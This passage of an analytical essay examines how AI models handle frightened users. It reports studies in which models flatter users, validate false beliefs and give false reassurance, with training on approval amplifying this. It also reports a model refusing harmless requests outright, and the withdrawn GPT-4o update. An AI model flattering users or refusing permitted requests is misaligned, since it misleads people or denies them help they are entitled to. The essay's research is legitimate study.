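Miss MB's general practitioner found an alternative to accepting or overruling her refusal. An assistant also has several options when a frightened user asks for something that may be a mistake.

### Six responses

Here are the assistant's options, in rough order of how much they intrude on the user's decision, applied to the traveller who wants to cancel Friday's flight and drive.

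| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Comply | It cancels the flight and plans the drive. |
| Comply and add a fact | It does both, but first tells him that driving is riskier. |
| Ask what he hopes to avoid | It finds out whether he fears a crash or four hours of terror. |
| Propose a reversible step or a delay | It plans the drive and suggests keeping the seat until morning. |
| Decline one part | It plans the drive but leaves him to cancel the flight himself. |
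| Refuse | It does neither. |

An assistant honours a preference when it complies with the request, whether or not it adds a fact. It questions the preference when it asks the person about it or proposes a delay. It overrides the preference when it declines some or all of the request.

The order isn't the same for everyone. For the woman hiding from her former partner, a night's delay could be worse than a refusal, because after a refusal she would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

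A fact helps only if the person gets it before the agent acts, and its wording matters. Liu suggests that assistants give people base rates, describe options in terms of both gains and losses, and express uncertainty as a range. For the traveller, that means giving the risk of death for both journeys, because "driving is 180 times as deadly" may replace one fear with another. Liu also warns that too many safeguards tire people and reduce their trust. Someone who gets accident statistics with every booking will soon stop reading them.

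Asking what the traveller hopes to avoid is more useful than asking whether he is sure. A frightened person can say he is sure without revealing anything. If he says what he dreads, the assistant knows whether to give him the accident figures or look for a train.

An assistant could also try to infer the motive without asking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that observes what people do on their computers and infers why they might be doing it. They tried it with 12 people for at least four days each. Actions based on these inferences met the participants' underlying needs significantly better and were just as useful for the immediate task. But the system relied on screenshots. A woman whose former partner may know her passwords has good reason not to want a record of her screen, so asking her about her motive would be much safer.

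### What the assistant might say

To the traveller, an assistant could reply:

> I can do that, but driving is the riskier way to make this trip. The chance of dying is about 1 in 190,000 by car and 1 in 33 million by plane, so both risks are very small. Are you worried about a crash, or about the hours on board? If it's the hours, I can look for a train. I can also plan the drive tonight and leave your seat booked until morning. If you'd rather cancel now, I'll do it.

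Without the last sentence, the delay would become a refusal. If he answers "cancel it", the assistant should cancel without repeating the figures.

The user with health anxiety is asking about the same symptom for the tenth time. Suppose the assistant's first answer was careful and listed the changes that would call for a doctor. It could now say:

> You haven't mentioned anything new since my first answer, so I'd only be repeating it. Each answer seems to have helped for a few minutes, and I don't think another would help for longer. Not knowing is horrible, but I think you can get through it. If you notice any of the changes I listed, it's important to call your doctor straight away. Otherwise, shall we write down your question for your next appointment?

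Here the assistant declines one part of the request but still offers help. It also avoids calling the symptom harmless, since the first answer could have been wrong. If the user reports a new symptom, the assistant should treat it as a new question.

To the woman in hiding:

> Yes. We'll start with your phone, then go through any shared accounts and tablets. If he might have access to your phone or accounts, it's safer to use a device he has never had access to, because he may notice the changes. If you think he could come tonight, it's best to call the emergency services. A domestic violence advocate can help you plan this safely, and I can find you a number. Which phone do you have?

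The assistant does what she asks and adds a fact she may need. It asks about her phone so that it can help, and doesn't test whether she means her request. The reply would also do little harm to someone who wrongly believed a stalker was following them, because it helps with precautions without confirming the belief.

### Why repeated reassurance can keep anxiety going

Refusing to reassure a frightened person seems unkind, so the second reply needs supporting evidence. Cognitive-behavioural therapists think that seeking reassurance works much like a compulsion. The answer brings relief, which rewards the person for asking, so they ask sooner the next time they feel doubt. The person also credits their relief to the answer rather than to the passing of time. Each answer leaves room for a new doubt, such as whether they described the symptom properly.

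In 1986 Paul Salkovskis and Hilary Warwick described this pattern in two patients with health anxiety, whose anxiety fell after reassurance and then returned. Two patients are little evidence, but there is more on *accommodation*, the clinical term for relatives changing their behaviour to spare an anxious person distress, commonly by answering the same question again and again. Monica Wu and colleagues combined 41 studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.4 between accommodation and symptom severity. This doesn't show which causes which, because people who are more ill probably also ask more of their families.

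A randomised trial by Eli Lebowitz and colleagues provides better evidence. It assigned the families of 124 children with anxiety disorders either to cognitive-behavioural therapy for the child or to a programme in which only the parents met the therapist. The parents in the programme learned to accommodate less, and their children improved about as much as the children who had therapy. But the programme also taught parents to acknowledge the child's fear and express confidence that the child could cope, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing accommodation. It does suggest that an assistant shouldn't refuse without offering support, which is why the sample reply both acknowledges the user's fear and expresses confidence that they can cope.

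The review by Zaboski and colleagues found no similar trial with a chatbot. The closest evidence concerns dependence more generally. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that those who used it more reported more emotional dependence on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so dependence may have led to the heavier use.

An assistant is also in a weaker position than the parents in Lebowitz's trial, who had a therapist to advise them and knew their child well. It may be talking to someone who has no diagnosis and no doctor. One way to justify declining a request is to get the user's agreement beforehand. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users have authorised to bring their actions into line with their own higher goals from goals that others define or enforce for them.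 When calm, a user could tell the assistant to stop after two answers about the same symptom. Declining the third request would then follow the user's own plan. The user could still cancel the arrangement, unlike a patient bound by a psychiatric directive.

### A rule for asking and overriding

A simple rule can illustrate why asking is easier to justify than overriding. It uses five quantities:

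- q is the chance that the preference rests on a correctable error.
- L is the loss if the assistant acts on that error.
- s is the chance that asking corrects it.
- c is the cost of asking.
- W is the wrong done by overriding a sound preference.

The assistant should ask if

q × s × L > c

and override only if

q × L > (1 − q) × W

The left side of the first test is the expected loss that asking would prevent. The second test compares the expected loss from honouring a mistaken preference with the expected wrong of overruling someone who wasn't mistaken.

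Suppose there is a 30% chance that a preference is mistaken (q = 0.3), and following a mistaken preference would do 100 units of harm (L = 100). Asking about the preference has a 50% chance of correcting a mistake (s = 0.5) and burdens the person by 2 units (c = 2), while overriding a sound preference would wrong them by 100 units (W = 100). Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than the burden of 2, so the assistant should ask. Overriding prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, but its expected wrong is 0.7 × 100 = 70, so the assistant should not override. If the other values stay the same, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 4%, while overriding requires a chance above 50%.

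The rule also shows why an assistant should usually ask only once. Imagine 100 users like this one, 30 of them mistaken. Asking corrects 15. If everyone whose preference is sound keeps it, 85 users still want the same thing, and 15 of those are mistaken, so q has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.18. This weakens the case for overriding. A second question is also less likely to work on people who have already resisted the first. If s drops from 0.5 to 0.1, asking again prevents an expected loss of about 1.8, which is less than the loss of 2 that asking causes, so the assistant should do as the user says.

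The result is different for the woman in hiding. Hiding does her little harm if she is wrong, so L might be only 10, but a delay exposes her if she is right, so c might be 20. Even if q were 0.3 and s were 0.5, asking whether she really needs to hide would prevent an expected loss of only 1.5, against a harm of 20 from the delay.

W includes the wrong of taking the decision from the traveller, so the threshold for overriding him is higher than the 34% in the earlier slow-train example. L should be smaller if refusing wouldn't prevent the loss. The traveller can cancel the flight on the airline's website in a few minutes, so refusing may only annoy him.

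One objection to the rule is that the assistant has to estimate every term. If it wrongly put q at 0.6 in the first example, overriding would win by 60 to 40. Its estimate would come mostly from the user's messages, and a model that had learned to associate frantic messages with mistakes would set q too high for people whose fear is accurate. It would repeat the error with every similar user. The test for asking is less sensitive to errors in q, since any value from 0.04 to 1 gives the same answer. The estimate of c matters more, as the woman's case shows.

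A deeper objection is that autonomy may not be something to trade off at all. If L is large enough, the rule permits overriding almost anyone. With L at 10,000 and W still at 100, a 1% chance of error would be enough. An assistant that reasoned this way about a patient refusing a life-saving operation would overrule her on a slight suspicion of error, which the judges in *Re MB* ruled out for competent patients.

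A defender of the rule could reply that W grows with the stakes, because people have the most reason to want control over their most serious decisions. But if W always rises in proportion to L, the stakes cancel out, and the test depends only on how likely an error is. Alternatively, the assistant could treat the user's right to decide as a limit on what it may do, and use the rule only to decide whether to ask. This fits the three users better. Asking leaves the decision with the user, at least until repeated questions become pressure.

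How the assistant overrides someone also matters. A single value of W could not cover both an open refusal, which leaves the user free to go elsewhere, and the case of an agent that keeps the traveller's seat and tells him it is gone, which also deceives him.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Developers' written rules lean towards respecting the user's choice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. A thousand-mile drive clearly falls within this rule.

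The constitution also asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It accepts only reliance on Claude that the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it. The user with health anxiety would probably not endorse asking ten times a day, but Claude has to guess this by estimating the user's idealised preference. Askell and colleagues limit such guesses by saying that Claude should not assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

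Two other passages apply to frightened users. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, so it could not leave the traveller's flight booked without telling him. It must also avoid misleading emphasis and persuasion that exploits people's biases. That rules out using pictures of car crashes to scare him into flying, even though the risk of driving is real.

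For uncertain cases, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the best reply for all of them. If they ask how to stop their apps from sharing their location, Claude can explain how, because the answer will help many of them and harm very few. If they ask Claude to confirm that someone is following them, it should not, because it has no evidence that any of them is being followed and a "yes" could make some of them more ill. This method works well for the woman in hiding because she needs only the help with her apps. It works less well for users in rare situations, since the best reply for the other 999 may be wrong for them.

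OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* includes respect for user freedom among its purposes. The February 2025 version already had a rule about supporting users in mental health discussions, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI has since added that models should support people's real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, described the aim as acknowledging feelings without reinforcing such beliefs.

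Two updates in 2026 dealt with related questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October 29 update that clarified guidance on human intent, memory and personalisation, among other subjects.

Separating feelings from beliefs works well for the traveller, whose belief an assistant can check against accident statistics. It is harder with the woman in hiding, because nothing in the conversation proves that her former partner is dangerous. An assistant would fail her if it treated her belief as unfounded just because it couldn't verify it.

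In OpenAI's tests, its models' compliance with the company's rules rose from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence and from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These figures measure how often replies matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted, not whether users fared better. The changes targeted psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence, which leaves out much ordinary fear.

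### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that matching a person's preferences is an unclear goal when those preferences change over time or conflict across contexts, as the traveller's do. They would judge an assistant by the standards of its role, including when that role is narrow.

The right reply to a request can depend on the assistant's role. Suppose a frightened traveller asks at midnight to cancel his flight. An airline's booking agent should tell him whether he will get a refund, but asking what he is afraid of would be prying. A personal assistant who has arranged his travel for years should say something before cancelling. A role can also justify declining a request. A pharmacist can refuse to sell a customer a tenth packet of painkillers without claiming to know what the customer truly wants.

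A general assistant has several roles at once, and they can call for different responses. A user with health anxiety may treat it as a search engine, a friend and a nurse in the same conversation. If the user keeps asking the same question, a search engine will return the same results, but a good nurse would notice. AI assistants are also too new to have settled standards, and developers mostly write the standards for now. The Decoder reports that more than 170 experts in psychiatry, psychology and medicine took part in OpenAI's changes. Their advice is valuable, but because clinicians see people who are ill, they may be less alert to the harm of treating an accurate fear as a symptom.

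### How assistants behave in tests

Assistants have often skipped the responses between honouring a preference and overriding it. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models support people's ability to shape their own lives. For each of six kinds of behaviour, four of which are relevant here, they used one AI model to write 500 simulated user messages and another to score the replies.

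| Behaviour | Average score | What the models typically did |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 12.8% | They answered without asking for crucial missing information. |
| Correcting misinformation | 30.7% | They neither mentioned the user's false claim nor repeated it. |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 38.7% | They expressed hesitation, then recommended a course of action anyway. |
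| Avoiding value manipulation | 41.6% | They mostly accepted the user's unusual values. |

The models came out in 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The scores also depend on what counts as support. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user may prefer being answered immediately to being asked a question, and the woman in hiding might too. But the result on misinformation is worrying in the traveller's case. If he mentions in passing that one flight in a thousand crashes, a model that ignores the remark leaves his mistake uncorrected.

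One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% on asking clarifying questions, far above the rest, but its score fell with almost any addition to the user's message, such as a word limit. A model that asks good questions in a test may stop asking them in a product that adds its own instructions.

The test of value manipulation most closely resembles the problem of respecting an odd preference. Its simulated users cared about something unconventional, such as numbers that read the same backwards, and had to give up money or another ordinary benefit to get it. Anthropic's models supported human agency best overall but scored lowest on this test, at 23.3%, because they more often steered users towards the ordinary benefit. An assistant with a similar tendency could press the traveller to fly even after he had explained that he knew the odds and couldn't bear the dread.

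In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when the user is mistaken and insistent. They turned each of 1,273 medical exam questions into two versions of a conversation between an AI model and a simulated patient. The patient described the case neutrally in one version, but in the other believed a wrong answer and stressed whatever seemed to support it, though the contrary evidence was still there. After three rounds, the model chose from four possible answers.

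The biased patients reduced accuracy in all six models, by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. The models drifted towards the patient's mistaken belief, which matched between 47% and 81% of their errors, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Zuo and colleagues then tried several remedies. Telling the models to look for bias in the patient's account changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. Telling them to consider all the relevant medical aspects raised accuracy more consistently, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. This suggests that an assistant may do better to examine the facts thoroughly than to look for distortions in the user's thinking. Examining the facts also avoids labelling the user as biased.

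In the most effective remedy, the original model talked to the patient and a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, gave the final answer from the transcript. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for five of the six models but slightly reduced it for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from using a better model, since accuracy also rose with neutral patients. When o1-mini handled the whole conversation itself, biased patients lowered its accuracy by only about two points. Newer models that reason before they answer may therefore resist this kind of pressure much better. The simulated patients were unusually stubborn, and the experiment did nothing to make them afraid.

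Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, studied requests from users in distress. In three invented conversations, a 30-year-old said that the day had felt like dying, then that people treated them as past their prime. Each conversation ended with a different request, either for a luxury item that would impress people, a way to meet someone famous, or help with losing weight, including drugs and surgery. Lee ran each conversation 100 times with each of three models, for a total of 900 sessions. Replies were scored separately on whether they told the user that the thing they wanted wouldn't solve the underlying problem, and whether they endorsed it or helped the user get it anyway.

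| Model | Said it wouldn't solve the problem | Helped with it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

All three models questioned the request, but Claude also overrode it every time, often asking four or more questions in one reply. GPT and Grok usually questioned the request and then honoured it. In one form of this, which Lee calls *adaptive capitulation*, the model agrees that the world is unfair to the user and uses that as a reason to help with the purchase.

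Lee argues that refusing ignores the user's right to information, while helping but voicing disapproval lets the user keep the shopping advice and ignore the disapproval. Lee suggests adding the smallest possible cue that invites the user to see the problem differently, without contesting what they want, but has not yet tested whether this works.

The 900 sessions come from only three conversations, so the numbers are less informative than they might seem. The scoring also counts almost any help as a failure, although a person who feels judged for their weight may still have a good reason to lose some. GPT frequently complied and added a fact, which is often the right response to a competent adult. Claude's refusal to discuss appetite suppressants with someone in acute distress is easier to defend than its refusal to recommend a handbag, because a handbag is unlikely to harm the user, who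 can return it.

Even the gentler responses can strongly influence what people do. In 2025 Lennart Luettgau and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Of this group, 75% later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, the group reported no greater well-being than people who had talked to it about their hobbies. The participants were not in a panic, and some may have exaggerated how much of the advice they followed. But if frightened people are as willing to follow advice, a suggestion to sleep on it will often persuade them to wait until morning, even when they need to leave that night.

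## What user approval teaches a model when users are afraid or mistaken

Developers write rules about when an assistant should question a frightened user, but they also train it on people's approval, which can work against those rules. If frightened people approve of soothing replies, training will make those replies more common. The size of the increase depends on how many raters are afraid and how hard the developer trains the assistant to earn good ratings.

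### How frightened raters can tip the reward

Statisticians call the formula given earlier, which developers use to turn choices between two answers into scores, the *Bradley-Terry model*.

Suppose that someone has found a lump and asks an assistant whether it is dangerous. An honest reply explains that most such lumps are harmless but that a doctor should examine it. A merely reassuring reply tells the user not to worry. In this invented example, calm raters prefer the honest reply 70% of the time and frightened raters prefer it 20% of the time. If a share f of the raters are frightened, the honest reply wins with probability

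P = 0.7 × (1 − f) + 0.2 × f = 0.7 − 0.5f

With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the honest reply a lead in reward of

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 30% of raters are frightened, the honest reply wins 55% of the time and the gap is about +0.20. If half are frightened, it wins 45% of the time and the gap is about −0.20. The gap is zero when 40% of raters are frightened. Above that, a single reward favours reassurance for everyone, including calm users, most of whom prefer the honest reply. Frightened raters can decide the result without being a majority because 80% of them prefer reassurance, while only 70% of calm raters prefer honesty.

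Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the Bradley-Terry model allows only for random slips. A million more ratings from the same mixture of people would only make the estimate of the −0.20 gap more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue more generally that random changes in raters' states of mind tend to average out, but a lasting shift in one direction can remain however many people give ratings.

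A preference model scores replies to a particular message, so the relevant figure is the share of frightened people among those rating replies to similar messages. That share could easily exceed 40% among people asking about a new lump at midnight, even though only about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues.

If frightened users also write differently from calm ones, the preference model can learn to score replies separately for each group. Calm users then get the honest reply. For frightened users, f is effectively 1 and the gap is −1.39, so they get reassurance even more reliably than before.

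The threshold of 0.4 also depends on having only two replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when the data leave out something that affects people's judgments, such as a rater's mood, training ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a measure taken from a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other replies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same connection between training and the Borda count when raters disagree with one another.

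Suppose that 30% of raters are frightened, so the honest reply beats the reassuring one 55% of the time. Now add an alarming reply that tells the user to go to hospital at once, and suppose it loses to the honest reply 60% of the time and to the reassuring reply 90% of the time. If raters compare every pair equally often, the honest reply wins 57.5% of its comparisons and the reassuring reply wins 67.5%. The reassuring reply now gets the higher reward, although most raters still prefer the honest reply when they see only those two.

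Frightened raters may be better judges than calm ones in the case of the woman hiding from her former partner, unlike in the earlier examples. A calm stranger might prefer a reply that gently asks whether she is overreacting, while someone in her position would choose one that explains how to turn off location sharing. A developer who discarded every rating given in fear would lose the ratings of the people who know most about this kind of danger.

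### How training enlarges a small difference

A split of 55 to 45 is close to indifference, but training can turn it into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how. A common training method raises the reward while penalising the assistant for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

new odds of an honest reply = original odds × exp(k × gap)

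where k measures how hard training pushes towards the reward. The table shows the result for k = 10 if the original model gave the two replies equally often.

| Share of frightened raters | Honest reply wins | Reward gap | Honest replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 | over 99% |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 | under 1% |

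When the share of frightened raters rises from 30% to 50%, the assistant goes from being honest seven times out of eight to about one time in eight. The value of k is invented, and real training only approximates the formula.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be 1 for a reply that shows some behaviour, such as false reassurance, and 0 for any other reply, and let r be a reply's reward. Then

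change in how often the behaviour occurs = Cov(g, exp(kr)) / E[exp(kr)]

where the covariance (how far the two quantities rise and fall together) and the average are taken over the original model's replies. With half the raters frightened, this gives an increase of 0.38 for reassurance, from 50% to 88%.

With light training, a model becomes more or less sycophantic depending only on whether sycophantic or honest replies score higher on average. With stronger training, rare replies with very high scores can outweigh the average. A developer might therefore check the preference model, find that honest replies score better on average, and still end up with a more sycophantic assistant.

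The change is also close to zero if the original model almost never shows the behaviour, because training has little to amplify. This may partly protect the traveller. If the original model reliably gives the right accident rates, training has few false ones to reward. The question about the lump has no such definite answer, so the original model will give a wider range of replies.

Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward were common and changed the assistant's behaviour in every set-up they tested. They also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy.

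That penalty doesn't fit frightened users well. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has revealed. But someone who fears that a lump is cancer wants the assistant to disagree, so a penalty on agreement would not prevent false reassurance and might encourage it. In the case of the woman in hiding, it would push the assistant to doubt a true belief, so the penalty can help only if someone already knows which beliefs are false.

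### What Claude's users approved of

The best evidence on what real users approve of comes from the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. It centers on *situational disempowerment*, the extent to which people's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't see what users valued or what they did afterwards, so they mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

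For example, a user with common symptoms may worry about having a rare disease. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the conversation has no potential for distorting reality if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, but severe potential if Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" meets it whether the human chose "mild", "moderate" or "severe".

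The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary, together with the results from a separate set of conversations that users had rated.

| Kind of distortion | A severe case | How often severe | Approval when there was potential | Approval when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion. | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
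| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant. | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life. | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Mild cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. It was also more common when users were more vulnerable.

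Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rare. About one conversation in 2,100 showed a user adopting a false belief, and about one in 5,600 showed a user acting against their own values. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

In conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, the assistant most often validated a false belief the user already held, and the user then built on its answer and asked for more. The assistant seldom invented the belief itself. Most of these conversations escalated. This could easily happen to a frightened person who wrongly believes that someone is following them.

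The ratings came from 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 in which a user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, a higher share of ratings were positive in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it.

After apparent harm, people who had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it tended to give poor ratings, but people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still approved. People can't mark down an assistant for an error they haven't noticed, so ratings contain some information about the mistakes people come to regret but very little about the false beliefs they keep. For example, a traveller who thinks that one flight in a thousand crashes would have no reason to complain about an assistant that agreed with him.

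This evidence is limited because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who click the rating buttons may also not be typical of users. The comparison was between kinds of distortion and didn't account for users' states of mind, so it can't show that frightened people approve more readily than others.

Timing could also explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. These conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, which would raise their approval rate above the average for the whole period.

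### What a preference model rewarded

User approval matters less if the preference model doesn't learn users' bias. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion, and kept the 360 most likely to get such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers checked which the preference model scored highest.

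A simple way to imitate stronger training is to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. In the example of the lump, if the reassuring reply always scored slightly higher, picking the best of four replies would select the honest one only one time in 16. With the real preference model, however, picking the highest-scoring replies did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

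The result counts against the simplest worry, that a preference model absorbs users' bias and strengthens it. Anthropic's model had also learned to favour honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset the bias. But the model did not reduce disempowering replies either, even though the researchers had chosen conversations where such replies were common.

Some of the replies that counted as disempowering look harmless. In one conversation, it is 1 p.m. and a user has a report due at 5 p.m. The user hasn't eaten, can't think straight and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat something, take ten minutes away from the computer and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but ends by leaving the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If these scores work as in the Bradley-Terry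 formula, the model predicts that people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

I think those people would be right. The user wants someone else to make a small decision, and nothing suggests this wish rests on an error. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Deference becomes more worrying when an equally exhausted user asks whether to end a marriage, because the assistant knows so little about the marriage and a mistake would be hard to undo.

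The grading was also unreliable. The model that classified the replies sometimes put identical advice in different categories because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant could learn to add such phrases without giving users any more control over their decisions.

### Sycophancy among people who are not in crisis

Users can prefer a misleading reply even when they aren't afraid. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

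Cheng and colleagues define sycophancy to include more than agreement with a user's stated beliefs. If a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant tells them they did what was right for them, it contradicts what the user said but gives the approval they wanted. This broader definition covers false reassurance, which Shapira and colleagues' definition misses.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. Afterwards, those whose chatbot had endorsed them rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right.

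Participants still preferred the chatbot that had this effect on them. They rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". In another experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their opinions just as much. Telling users to be wary of AI may therefore do little to protect them.

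The chatbots in these experiments either endorsed or disapproved of what people had done, with no neutral version, so the disapproval may explain part of the difference. All the participants lived in the United States. Cheng and colleagues designed the experiments to limit the risk to participants, so the results are weak evidence about people in a panic. The experiments do show that people in an ordinary dispute will reward an assistant for making their judgment worse. Fear could strengthen this tendency, but a frightened person might also value a second opinion more than someone who wants to win an argument.

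The 11 models date from around the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may be less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. In Lee's more recent test, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 usually questioned a distressed user's request and then helped with it anyway. A developer could count the questioning as an improvement in honesty, but the user would still get much the same help.

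### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It could have encouraged a traveller who wanted to cancel a flight at midnight to go ahead.

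OpenAI combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is the clearest public case of user approval helping to make an assistant worse, but the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. If that explanation is right, a developer can't judge the effect of users' ratings in isolation, because it depends on what else the assistant is rewarded for.

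None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had liked it.

The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. These are largely measures of the same kind of approval that the model had just been trained to win. If that approval is misleading, a test based on it will be misleading in the same way. The expert testers were useful because they were judging something other than approval.

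OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials go well. It noticed this problem within days because the change was obvious. A model that became slightly too comforting, and only with frightened people, could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Paid raters and distressed users

Developers get their ratings from paid raters and from users. Paid raters compare replies to other people's messages, whereas users rate replies to their own, often while the problem is still on their minds.

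Paid raters who read the question about the lump don't have the lump themselves, so they should find it easier to value an honest reply. The same distance may make it harder for them to see what the woman in hiding needs. Raters can still be under strain of their own, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that lasting stress at work could change which replies raters prefer. For example, the same workers may move between labelling disturbing material and ranking an assistant's replies, and carry the strain from one task to the other.

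Stressful working conditions may shift how raters judge replies, but this is a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain in this kind of work comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and much less is known about people who rank replies. Developers rarely publish anything about raters' workloads, breaks or previous tasks, so outsiders can't easily check. Developers often control quality by looking for raters who disagree with the rest. If the hypothesis is correct, that method could miss the problem, because people working under the same stressful conditions might all shift in the same direction.

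Paid raters can reward sycophancy even when they aren't under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a 2023 study that analyzed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. This ordinary preference for agreement may account for most of the bias in paid ratings.

The Claude ratings and the GPT-4o update both provide direct evidence that distressed users can approve of harmful replies. But neither source includes data on how frightened users were when they gave feedback, or compares a person's ratings during a panic with the same person's ratings when calm. We therefore have no real measurements to replace the 70% and 20% in the invented example. Without them, a developer can't tell whether frightened users are numerous enough, or rate differently enough, to change which replies are rewarded.

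### Checking whether ratings are reliable

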